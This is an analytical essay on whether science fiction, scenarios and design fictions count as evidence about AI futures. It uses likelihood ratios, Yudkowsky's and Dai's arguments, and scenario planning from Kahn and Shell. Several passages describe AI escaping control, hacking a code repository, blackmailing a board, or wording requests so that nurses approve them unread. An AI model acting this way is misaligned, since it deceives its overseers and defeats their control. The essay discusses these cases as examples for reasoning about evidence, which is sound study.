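# Fiction and Speculative Design as Evidence about AI Futures

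## What counts as fiction, speculative design and evidence

People told stories about thinking machines long before engineers could build anything like them, and novelists and film-makers still do so to entertain. Forecasters and planners write accounts of how the coming years with artificial intelligence (AI) might go, and designers make products, documents and rooms that belong to an imagined future. Some of this material reaches people who make decisions about real AI. For example, officials mention films, companies commission stories, and researchers ask members of the public what they think of invented devices. Philosophers, psychologists, historians of technology and design researchers have all asked what such material can show, often using the same words to mean different things.

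In 2023 US President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is the Entity, an AI that has escaped human control and sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, killing the crew. On 30 October that year, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with Biden and told Boak and O'Brien (2023, *Biden signing new AI order*) that if the president had not been worried about AI beforehand, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

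By Reed's account, besides watching the film, Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry, and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation. The order also followed months of meetings with scientists, executives and campaigners. An opinion writer on Fox News nonetheless criticized the use of fictional scenarios as reasons to regulate, and gave the film as a prominent example. The writer argued that comparing fictional AI with real AI is like comparing a teddy bear with a grizzly bear, though this analogy seems to make real AI the more alarming of the two, which is the opposite of the writer's view.

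Biden might have picked up an idea from the film of how an AI could come to sink a submarine, if the screenwriters had thought it through. He might also have noticed that the people behind an expensive action film expected audiences in 2023 to accept a rogue AI as a villain. He could not have learned that an AI had sunk a submarine, because he knew that none had. Reed also learned something about Biden from his response to the film.

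### Kinds of invented future

Science fiction is storytelling, in any medium, about a world that differs from the author's own because of some imagined science or technology. A well-known example is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network named Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Science fiction writers are expected to tell a good story, but they don't claim that its events are likely. The form also biases how technology is portrayed. In *The Future Is Now*, a study of how scientists and film-makers work together, Kirby (2010) points out that the plots of popular films need devices that work, except when the drama depends on whether they will.

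A scenario is a written account of one way the future could unfold, usually meant to support planning or forecasting. *AI 2027*, published by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows an imaginary AI company as it hands more and more of its own research to its AI systems, and has two alternative endings. Parts of it read like a thriller, but unlike thriller writers, the forecasters present each step as something that could happen and will argue for it if challenged. Kirby uses "speculative scenario" for nearly the opposite, a situation that film-makers know to be impossible but make look plausible, such as the manned trip to the centre of the Earth in *The Core* (2003).

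Kirby also coined the term diegetic prototype, for a technology that a film shows working as an ordinary part of its story's world, which film scholars call the diegesis. The study's main example is *Threshold* (1981), in which a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who had invented such a heart, designed the one on screen. In the script, a patient's body rejects a donated heart, so that the audience sees the need for a machine. Doctors assure the woman that she will be the same person afterwards, and the device gives a faint, reassuring whirr when the surgeon switches it on. An AI example is the operating system in *Her* (2013), which talks to a lonely man through an earpiece, sorts out his email and becomes his companion, while passers-by chat to systems of their own. Strictly, Kirby's term applies only when an advocate behind the depiction wants the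 technology built, but designers who borrowed the term have mostly dropped that condition.

A design fiction is an invented object or document from an imagined future, such as a manual or a product catalogue, which its makers use to prompt discussion of that future. One example would be a pharmacy leaflet that explains, in the usual flat prose, how a patient may appeal against a dose set by an AI doctor. The leaflet has no characters or plot, and readers have to work out what sort of health service would print it. People tend to do this by talking with others, which is why designers often bring their fictions to workshops.

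Design fiction is one branch of speculative design, the wider practice of designing things to raise questions about possible futures rather than to sell. In 2007 the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who popularized the term "speculative design", produced a set of robots that included a highly intelligent one with a body so limited that its owner had to carry it. The robot raises the question of what people would want from a clever machine that depended on them, and it can do so in a gallery, without a story world around it. Design Informatics' *Speculative Design and Futures*, a statement of method from a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, draws the boundary more widely. It groups design fiction, critical design, futures studies and several other approaches under one heading, and lists "co-speculation" with the public as one purpose.

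An experiential future, a term that the futurist Stuart Candy did much to spread, is an imagined future staged so that people can spend time inside it. Visitors might queue in a mock benefits office, answer an AI caseworker's questions and leave with a printed refusal. A scenario could describe the same office, but its readers would not experience it firsthand. These categories overlap, and drawing strict boundaries between them does little good. The printed refusal on its own is a design fiction, and if somebody filmed the office for a drama, the caseworker would be a diegetic prototype in a piece of science fiction.

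### Evidence as a ratio

"Evidence" also needs a fixed meaning, because in ordinary talk it covers anything that somebody brings up in support of a view. In the stricter sense, evidence for a claim is an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if the claim is false)

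Suppose a tenant wonders whether the woman upstairs is away this week. She travels about one week in five. This morning her post is uncollected in the hall. That happens 80% of the time when she is away and 10% of the time when she is at home, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8.

In a hundred such weeks, she is away for 20, and post piles up in 16 of those. She is at home for the other 80, and post piles up in 8 of those. She is therefore away in 16 of the 24 weeks with post in the hall, so seeing the pile should raise the tenant's probability that she is away from 20% to about 67%. In odds, one to four multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives two to one. The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If she travelled only one week in fifty, the same pile would raise the probability from 2% to about 14%, and the tenant should still bet that she is at home.

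Suppose the tenant also sees a lamp shining in her window at six o'clock. The lamp is on a timer and comes on at six whether or not she is there, so the ratio is 1 and the lamp is not evidence either way. If the tenant has a 5% chance of hearing her radio when she is away and a 50% chance when she is at home, the ratio for hearing it is 0.1, which is evidence against the claim that she has gone. If a second neighbour reports the same pile of post, the tenant should not multiply by eight again, because both of them are looking at one pile.

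Biden's experience with voice cloning fits this pattern easily. If no machine could copy a voice, he would almost certainly not have heard a convincing copy, so the demonstration was strong evidence that machines could. With the film, it is easier to mistake what was observed. Viewers observed only that some screenwriters had written a scene in which an AI sinks a submarine. The standard case against fictional evidence is that they would have written it whether or not such an AI is possible.

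Public arguments about AI seldom separate fiction, speculative design and evidence. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), they were responding to OpenAI's admission that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), published six days later, describes the same bill as "inspired by science fiction scenarios".

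In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a separate kill-switch bill, but another senator objected and blocked it. Kennedy argued from a worst case in which an AI that improves its own design escapes human control, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two days after the objection, the columnist Steven Greenhut used the plot of *The Terminator*, where there was no single plug to pull, to discuss whether anyone could switch off a hostile AI in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). He also cited a British research centre's count of 1,664 real loss-of-control incidents that year and remarked that it read like a scene from the film.

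A hacking incident, a chain of reasoning about a worst case and a film plot all bear on that dispute, but the strength of each as evidence needs its own estimate. Calling the incident science fiction does not weaken it as evidence, and the film does not become stronger evidence because a true report resembles it.

### Three claims about one story

A likelihood ratio depends on both the observation and the claim, so the same film can be worthless as evidence for one claim and quite informative about another. People who cite a story as evidence may be making any of three kinds of claim. The first is about the future, for example that something like the Entity is possible, is likely, or would behave as it does in the film. The second is about the story's maker and the maker's culture, for example that Americans in the early 2020s had begun to fear software more than foreign spies. The third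 is about the audience, based on how people respond to the story. It is easy to slip from one kind of claim to another mid-argument, and a study that would settle one usually does little to settle the others.

Testing a story's claim about the future means comparing it with events. Someone has to decide, before looking at the outcome, what the story commits its author to and by what date, then count the misses as well as the hits and ask how well a guess would have done. Journalists often fall short of this when they ask whether a film came true. *Minority Report* (2002) is a favourite example, and *Precog visions*, an analysis of that coverage, follows three technologies that the press associates with the film: gesture-controlled screens, targeted advertising and predictive policing. A list of things that did turn up leaves out whatever else in the film did not. Many claims about AI cannot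 be scored yet because the events lie ahead, so researchers must instead judge the reasoning or run experiments with simulated versions of the technology.

Claims about makers require different research, into who made the story, when, for whom and with whose money, because the text alone can mislead. A historian who had only seen *Threshold*, with its calm patient and confident surgeon, might conclude that Americans in 1981 were comfortable with mechanical hearts. Kirby looked at the production instead, found that eleven medical doctors were listed as science consultants, and reads the calm as the doctors' response to a public they thought was frightened. A single film is also a small sample of a culture, and some of its content comes from its genre, since an action film must have a villain. To draw conclusions about a period or a country, researchers need many works and something to compare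 them with.

Claims about an audience need evidence from people. The cleanest design randomly assigns them to the story or to something else, then asks both groups the same questions. Interviews and workshops offer less control but let researchers hear people's reasons. Reed's anecdote is neither kind of evidence. It concerns one viewer, Biden, who by Reed's own account may well have been worried already, and there is no comparison with someone who watched a different film. Chance remarks can still be informative in a small way. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where the congressman Eric Burlison heard how one company used AI to automate its factories and called it "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen". His remark is fair evidence of which images come to a lawmaker's mind when the subject is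 AI, but poor evidence about factories.

A story's influence is a separate matter from its accuracy, though the two are the most often confused. In December 1982, a little over a year after the film *Threshold* opened, surgeons at the University of Utah implanted the first permanent artificial heart in a living patient. They used Jarvik's heart, which researchers had already tried in animals and on which Jarvik had modelled the heart in the film, so the film is less prophetic than it looks. A story and a later event can match because the author reasoned well, because the author knew about work under way in a laboratory, because the story helped to bring the event about, or by luck. Kirby describes film-makers and scientists who hope their films will help to bring about what they depict. Comparing the dates of a film and a later event will not tell a historian which explanation is correct.

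Influence can also make a story less accurate. In remarks published by the Walker Art Center, Kirby compares some disaster films to the Ghost of Christmas Future in Dickens, which shows Scrooge a bleak future that he can still avert by changing his ways. If the audience acts on such a warning and prevents the catastrophe, the film's forecast turns out to be wrong because the warning worked. Judging accuracy requires only a record of what later happened, but to establish influence a researcher has to find out who saw the story, what they did next, and what they would have done without it. If a historian found a diary entry proving that *Dead Reckoning* had hurried Biden's order along, we would learn something about the order, but the odds that any AI will behave like the Entity would not change.

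## Can an invented story support a belief about the future?

When the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up the dangers of advanced AI, the subject he writes about, the first reply was more than half the time a remark about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains what he thought was wrong with that reply. To generalize from fictional evidence is to treat events that an author invented as if somebody had observed them. Yudkowsky coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that carries the essay. His argument applies even though hardly anyone believes that the films are true.

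### Why a story is a poor sample

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that storytellers are trying to hold an audience. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That may be much more probable than a robot invasion that human heroes repel, but it would be no fun to watch. Someone who estimated the odds of catastrophe from films would find many narrowly won wars and almost no sudden extinctions, but those proportions would reflect only what sells tickets.

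Yudkowsky thinks readers can't adequately correct for this, for instance by discounting heroic victories, because a forecaster spreads probability over many outcomes and a novelist has to pick one. In his parody, a hero creeps into an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. The author has to decide what happens, even if the characters don't know. Each detail the author adds makes the whole story less probable, since several events together can never be more probable than any one of them (the conjunction rule). A short title like *The Matrix* then makes all these details feel like a single idea.

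Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*. He calls this a 100-bit proposition, raised without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering. The numbers are only illustrative. Each bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds. A 100-bit proposition starts at odds of about one to 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits bring the odds to one to four, and ten more would bring them to 256 to one in favor. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to identify which possibilities are worth considering, and someone who starts from a film has skipped that step.

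Viewers can know that a film is invented and still reason from it as if it were evidence. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet when Yudkowsky talked about building a very smart AI, people would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on some other planet. In his words, a film is "not believed, but it is cognitively available". Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if it had to be one of them. *Star Trek* viewers who heard about brain-computer interfaces wondered if we would all become Borg, the show's cold half-machine conquerors, but few asked how anyone could know that linking minds by computer makes people less nice.

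He thought fiction did the most damage to people's own imagination, because the stories they remember come to mind first and leave little room for other ideas. Experiments can test whether a film shifts the estimates of people who disbelieve it. The points about authors' motives and about single plots would stand even if he turned out to be wrong about that.

### A rogue-AI novel as an observation

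A story can still have some evidential value, and Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise. In one discussion, somebody cited Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would not increase intelligence much, because its most advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was treating a fictional character as real. He could properly say only that Vinge chose to depict Blumenthal as crippled, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best forecast. A commenter on Gyrodiot's later LessWrong post, *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), wrote that fictional evidence can be treated like any other evidence, "as long as you don't mix up the referents".

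A thriller might describe an AI that runs a hospital group's computers, copies itself to the outside world and blackmails the board. As with *Dead Reckoning*, the only evidence is that somebody wrote the story. The claim might be that within twenty years some AI will permanently escape its owners' control. If the claim is true, perhaps 90 in 100 writers of AI thrillers will write about an AI escaping, and if it is false, perhaps 88 will, because a thriller needs a threat either way. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 88, or about 1.02, so a reader who began at 10% should move to 10.2%. Fifty such thrillers would add little, since their authors share a genre and read one another's work.

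Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *What is Evidence?*, helps explain that low figure. It describes evidence as a chain of cause and effect that runs from a thing to a mind. For example, light bounces off an untied shoelace, enters an eye, and produces a belief about the shoelace. Events in the 2040s can't influence a novelist writing today in this way, but existing facts can, such as how hospitals look after their passwords.

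Suppose a novelist spent fifteen years testing hospital networks for weaknesses and is known for including only break-ins she has made work. In her book, an AI gets out through a maintenance account that the scanners' supplier never closed. If hospitals commonly leave such accounts open, there might be a 30% chance that she would choose this route for her plot, and if they don't, 3%. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a reader who had thought it 20% likely that hospitals commonly leave them open should now think it about 71% likely. For the claim that an AI would want to leave the hospital, the ratio is near 1, because she needed the escape for her plot whether or not a real AI would want to leave.

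The philosopher Gregory Currie doubts most claims that literature teaches us things. But according to Lamarque's review of his 2020 book, *Imagining and Knowing*, he accepts that readers can pick up historical or geographical facts from fiction if they can reasonably assume that the author is reliable. They have to learn about her reliability from somewhere other than the story, and once they have, they would do better to read her conference talks, which don't have to serve a plot. Scored records of what past authors got right would also give better ratios than the ones I made up here.

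### Hypotheses from fiction

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, replied to Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010). Dai agreed that fiction provides little evidence, but argued that it can provide insight. A perfect reasoner would have no use for insight, having already thought of every hypothesis and worked out its consequences, but people overlook whole possibilities. For Dai, a main form of insight is a hypothesis that someone had never considered and that deserves a real share of their probability. Dai credited another Vinge novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), with several ideas that influenced the course of Dai's life.

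This kind of insight often consists of noticing an assumption. Imagine a hospital manager who thinks a dosing system is safe because it must ask a nurse before it changes anything. She reads a story in which the AI words its requests so smoothly that tired nurses approve all of them without reading them. The story gives her no evidence about her own hospital, but she notices she had been assuming that nurses think about a request before approving it, and she now knows to check the approval logs. If the logs show that her nurses typically approve a page of text in two seconds, that is evidence that they aren't reading the requests.

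Dai's reply fits Yudkowsky's own arithmetic well. If most of the effort goes into finding which possibilities are worth considering, a story that supplies a good one is very useful. The dispute is over how good the possibilities supplied by stories are. One commenter on Dai's post argued that in a sane world people would get their ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, and that asking which weakly plausible setting would entertain an audience is a poor substitute. The commenter contrasted *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. The paperclip maximizer is also an invented story, so the objection must be to the purpose of the invention rather than to fiction as such.

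Other readers in that discussion had mixed experiences. One first understood the idea of an efficient goal-seeking agent from the T-1000, the killer robot in *Terminator 2*, but remarked that a real one would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear line of sight. Another at first thought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given them an amazingly useful perspective, but later decided it had made them too paranoid. Readers who are asked for their insights will mostly remember the good ones, so a thread like this can't show how often fiction misleads.

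*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) turns Dai's distinction into a procedure. The paper lists what any generally intelligent system would need, and allows speculative fiction to suggest candidates. It relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, how someone arrives at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, how they support it. A candidate stays on the list only if at least two independent research traditions support it, and a story never counts as one. One candidate is symbol grounding, the problem of how a system's symbols come to refer to things in the world when the system defines them only by other symbols. Bakshi finds an early version of this problem in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", but records it only as an anticipation.

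This answers the complaint about evidence, but not Yudkowsky's complaint about attention. Tests can eliminate bad candidates, but they can't add the ones that no storyteller found interesting enough to write about. Bakshi also defends the use of fiction by citing its record of anticipating problems that researchers later formalized. That record leaves out the misses, as do the press lists of what *Minority Report* got right.

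### Reasoning with a story in mind

People often use a story more directly than Dai's account allows. In *Reasoning Through Narrative*, the philosopher Flowerree (2024) imagines telling a discouraged graduate student the tale of St George and ending with "You are George; your dissertation is the dragon." The student concludes that he must keep going although he is weary, and that he will have his life back afterwards, but not that he should buy armour. Flowerree asks how anyone can reason well from a premise they know to be false, such as "I am George".

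On Flowerree's account, a story is neither true nor false until somebody applies it. A listener first settles on a version that prompts certain inferences, which Flowerree calls a narrative frame, and then puts real people and things into its roles. This produces claims about what is possible, likely, permitted or required, which can be true or false. A frame is reliable if a person mostly reaches accurate conclusions in the situations where she uses it, and she is then justified in relying on it, at least until something counts against it. She need not know why it works, just as a navigator can use an astrolabe without knowing how accurate it is. A false narrative is one that leads people to false conclusions across the situations where they use it. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* can therefore be a good guide to slavery even though Harriet Beecher Stowe invented its characters.

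Fiction can support a belief about the world when people can check the story against experience, which is why it has trouble with unprecedented events. Most adults have seen what happens to people who cry wolf too often, so they can check that fable. Flowerree points out that a student has extra reason to listen to an adviser who has watched other students finish. Nobody has comparable experience with machines much cleverer than their makers, so nobody can say whether "this is Skynet" would be a reliable judgment about one. Real incidents are starting to provide that experience for narrower predictions, such as that a model will get around a restriction.

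A story also doesn't determine how it should be applied. Flowerree recalls a St George poster that was popular in women's dorm rooms in the American South in the early 2000s, where the typical owner saw herself as the princess waiting for rescue. Another woman could buy the same poster and see herself as George, with patriarchal marriage norms as the dragon. Viewers of *The Terminator* can conclude that machines should never control weapons, or that brave people will win in the end, and the film gives them no way to choose between these conclusions.

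### Stories as long thought experiments

Philosophers and physicists often invent situations and claim to learn from them. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that fiction does the same thing at greater length. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) summarizes her argument. A laboratory experiment isolates one feature of nature from everything that might obscure it, and a thought experiment does this in the imagination, by fixing some conditions and working out what follows. A novelist also selects and isolates, contriving circumstances so that a pattern stands out. If a short thought experiment can teach us something, Elgin sees no reason why a long one can't.

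Borstner and Todorović reply that the comparison fails because a novel is full of emotional language, symbols and subplots. In an experiment these would be confounders, extra factors that could be producing the result. Even philosophy's bare thought experiments contain confounders. Researchers have found that when a scenario sacrifices some people to save others, the victims' ethnicity and nationality affect readers' moral judgements. Borstner and Todorović expect much more of this in fiction. They grant that a skilled reader can extract a thought experiment from a story. Ursula Le Guin's *The Matter of Seggri* starts almost like one, with a planet where there are sixteen adult women for every man. But the reader should then test the extracted case by itself.

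De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) take the opposite view in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, partly because of experiments that Borstner and Todorović also cite. In these experiments, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers judged cases of killing one person to save five. Those who first read about pushing or dropping someone in front of a trolley were more likely to judge the cases equivalent than those who first read about flipping a switch. Borstner and Todorović see this as a reason to remove detail. De Smedt and De Cruz think that people reason in context anyway, so philosophers should put the detail back and see what difference it makes.

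One example is an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which machines called Cylons hunt the last human survivors through space. The leaders suspect that the enemy is tracking one passenger ship, and they destroy it even though 1,345 people may still be on board. The pursuit stops, and 47,973 people survive. Viewers feel the weight of the decision, which readers of a two-line trolley problem generally don't. But the pursuit stops because the scriptwriters made it stop. They had also wanted the pilots to see passengers at the windows, but the network objected, so the broadcast version shows only an ambiguous movement. An episode like this may help someone think about whether the leaders were right, given what they knew, but it can't help anyone estimate how often such a sacrifice would work.

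The same division appears in two works about simulated worlds. In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), a scientist who helps run a simulated society discovers that his own world is also a simulation. Bostrom reached a related conclusion in a 2003 paper, using a probability argument that critics can attack line by line. De Smedt and De Cruz note that the novel goes further into what the creators of simulated people would owe them. That is a fair claim for fiction, but Bostrom's paper is the better source on whether we live in a simulation. The philosopher of science John Norton would generalize the point. He holds that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form, so on his view any support for the conclusion would remain without the picture.

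Writing a story may teach more than reading one. *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* (Uckelman, 2024) proposes that writing fiction, especially science fiction and fantasy, is a philosophical method. A writer who wants an AI in her story to leave a locked building has to decide who opens the door and why, and may find no convincing answer. This shows her that her idea depended on a step she can't supply, though a better writer might be able to.

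### What readers learn from literature

The dispute about AI films is a small part of an old one about whether literature teaches anything. The philosopher Jerome Stolnitz called artistic truths "distinctly banal", and said that the truth we get from *Pride and Prejudice* is that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart. In the passage Vidmar quotes in *Literature and Truth*, he adds that such truths never add up to a body of knowledge, so nobody minds when they contradict each other. Vidmar objects that Stolnitz has too simple an idea of what makes art valuable to the mind.

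That may be so, but the remark about contradiction raises a serious problem for anyone who wants forecasts from fiction. Peter Lamarque, who is sympathetic to scepticism, describes a critic who finds the theme "hope springs eternal" in one novel and "hopelessness prevails" in another. The critic isn't disturbed and doesn't consult psychologists to find out which is right. Lamarque doesn't consider this a fault, because critics care about how well an author develops a theme. But it means that literary culture has no routine for discarding false ideas, so a novel about an obedient machine and one about a murderous machine can both stay in print for a century.

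Introducing a *Book Symposium* on his work, Currie does not deny that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs and even knowledge, but he objects that philosophers and literary theorists have made ambitious claims without looking for empirical support. He worries that because novelists tell us exactly what their characters are thinking, readers could become overconfident about real minds. He also questions the idea that novels show us what it is like to be in prison or in slavery, because he finds no evidence about how the imagined experience relates to the real one. He suggests that learning from fiction may be partly a pretence, an extension of the game of treating the characters as real. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's 2020 review of *Imagining and Knowing* starts from a double standard that Currie noticed, in which people who say that fiction does harm rightly have to produce evidence, while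 people who say it does good seldom do.

Brian Boyd, a literary scholar, replied in *Learning from Fiction?* that Currie has the wrong picture of science. Boyd argues that scientists aim at bold, imaginative discoveries, which often overturn what seemed secure, so imagination can't be the weakness that separates fiction from knowledge. He is right about how scientists get their ideas. But a conjecture in physics becomes knowledge after other people have tried to refute it, and readers seldom try to refute a novelist's conjectures. Boyd's point therefore helps Dai and Bakshi more than it helps anyone who wants to take a forecast from a novel.

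### Storylistening

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Claire Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, still want governments to use stories as evidence. In *Storylistening* (2022), they propose that experts gather evidence from stories, and from how people engage with them, to inform public decisions. In a 2022 article on climate change, they define narrative evidence as the product of an expert's critical engagement. A minister would therefore receive a scholar's analysis of a novel rather than be asked to believe the novel itself. Dillon, Craig and Tasker (2026), in *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, distinguish this from the more familiar use of stories in policy, which is to persuade.

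They give stories four functions:

- **Points of view.** A story can change how people frame a problem. Le Guin's "Vaster than Empires and More Slow" includes alien as well as human perspectives on an environment. Dillon and Craig do not rest this on empathy, and consider the evidence that reading makes people kinder surprisingly thin.
- **Collective identities.** Groups form around shared stories, so economists, for example, could study popular stories about the economy to understand what people believe and do.
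- **Modelling.** Jane Austen's novels give readers some sense of the rules of middle-class life in her time while leaving out war and colonialism, much as any model leaves things out. Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* works through the government, skills and habits that a zero-waste society would need on a long space flight.
- **Anticipation.** Stories can widen the range of futures that people consider. Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957) imagined the aftermath of nuclear war in the same period as Herman Kahn's calculations of death rates.

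Dillon and Craig nearly agree with Yudkowsky about points of view. They discuss the red-eyed Terminator that news editors put beside reports on AI, and want people who see it to ask questions. They also warn about "narrative deficits", the gaps that popular stories leave. For example, there are fewer stories about AI as a distributed system than about humanoid robots. Yudkowsky had drawn up a similar list of neglected topics in 2007. He advised people to keep the films out of the discussion, whereas Dillon and Craig would bring in an expert to explain how the films affect it. Dillon and Craig's point about identities doesn't conflict with his argument, since it concerns the people who tell and hear the stories.

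Dillon and Craig argue that any scientific model is a form of fiction, because it represents the world only indirectly. Models do resemble fiction in their simplifications, but climate modellers compare their output with measurements and change the model when it is wrong. A novelist such as Robinson has no such obligation. Dillon and Craig partly concede the point when they require analysts to assess a story's "metonymic legitimacy", meaning whether its particulars stand for the general matter. An analyst can judge that only by knowing about the general matter from other sources.

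Dillon and Craig's case for anticipation includes the financial crash of 2008. Two British scholars, Tim Besley and Peter Hennessy, told the Queen that nobody saw it coming because of "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". Dillon and Craig suggest that listening carefully to earlier fiction about finance might have helped. Perhaps it would have, by leading more people to consider a crash possible. But the novels would have been weak evidence that a crash was near unless novelists wrote noticeably more of them before crashes than at other times.

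The practical work so far has made modest claims. One project studies how people in the mid-twentieth century listened to stories about nuclear weapons, and what today's nuclear policymakers can learn from that. Another concerns the future uses of space. In its report, *Reading the Stars* (2024), the team says the value of its findings lies in the issues it selected and the attention it gave to evidence on the margins of current debate. Yudkowsky's objection to treating a plot as a precedent doesn't apply to a list of neglected issues. The team could test whether the novels improved its list by asking a separate group of space lawyers and engineers to draw one up without them.

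## How futures researchers build scenarios

Novelists can start from a character or an image, while people who write scenarios for governments and companies usually start by listing forces that could change those organizations' surroundings, then follow steps that someone else could check. Those steps, and the writers' reasons for taking them, determine what the finished scenario can be evidence for.

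### From Kahn to Shell

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn spent time with, suggested calling the stories scenarios, according to Art Kleiner's profile *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Pierre Wack, the subject of the profile and a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, borrowed Kahn's idea.

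In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes his first attempt at building scenarios, for Shell's French business in about 1970. Shell did not know how much natural gas there would be to compete with oil, or whether France would open up a market that favoured national oil companies. Combining two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios, but they were little help. Managers already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the scenarios suggested only obvious strategies that conflicted with each other.

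Wack's team then looked for future events that were already settled. Wack compares these to the effects of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the river can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and at the cities downstream some days later. The team found that no major oil exporter had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the revenue. Iran could use the money, but its reserves would soon shrink, so it would want higher prices instead of higher output. Saudi Arabia had the oil, but would earn more than it could usefully spend. The major exporters therefore had little reason to pump as much as the consuming countries expected.

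In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. The first had a disruption in oil supply around 1975. The second described what would have to happen for supplies to stay sufficient, and one version depended on three unlikely conditions. Companies had to find huge reserves in every oil province, producing countries had to sell as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough at 30% for each province. If the results in the five provinces were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be about one in 400. Wack's team applied the conjunction rule, which Yudkowsky used to argue against trusting stories, by writing out the comfortable future in enough detail for managers to see how unlikely it was.

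Shell's planners had warned that the price of oil might go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, but in the months after their presentations no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres had acted on the warning. The oil shock came in autumn 1973, sooner than the planners had expected, and by 1975 the price had reached $13. Wack decided that his real job was to change how managers pictured their business, which a good document could not do alone.

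According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future", and Wack advised companies to stop looking for better forecasts. But by 1973 his team considered the oil disruption certain and included it in all their main scenarios, and much of the method's fame comes from that forecast.

### Four worlds on two axes

The standard method today is called intuitive logics, which *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces to Kahn and Wack. Its most familiar form is still the grid that disappointed Wack. Planners list the driving forces, choose two that are both important and uncertain, and draw them as crossed axes. *Scenarios*, a worksheet from the British Government Office for Science, gives groups 45 to 60 minutes to agree on the axes. The groups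 then describe each world, name it and discuss what it would mean for them.

Suppose a court service is considering replacing its staff interpreters with an AI system on a ten-year contract. Its planners list what could change: the price, the system's accuracy in rare languages, the law, the supply of trained interpreters, the languages defendants speak, and jurors' trust in machines. They choose two of these as the axes for their scenarios.

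| | The law accepts a machine alone | The law requires a human in the room |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is reliable in rare languages** | *Earpieces*: hearings start on time and the plan saves money | *Two interpreters*: courts must rehire people to sit beside a machine that seldom errs |
| **The system is unreliable in rare languages** | *Retrials*: courts save on interpreters, then pay for appeals | *Waiting list*: hearings stop because the interpreters have found other work |

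The planners then test the plan against each world. British officials call this "windtunnelling", according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016). Dismissing all the interpreters works only in *Earpieces*. A three-year contract that keeps human interpreters for serious trials would cost more in that world but would be bearable in all four. Following Wack, a planner should also ask what is already settled. Most people who will qualify as interpreters in three years have probably started training, so if enrolment has collapsed, all four worlds should include a shortage.

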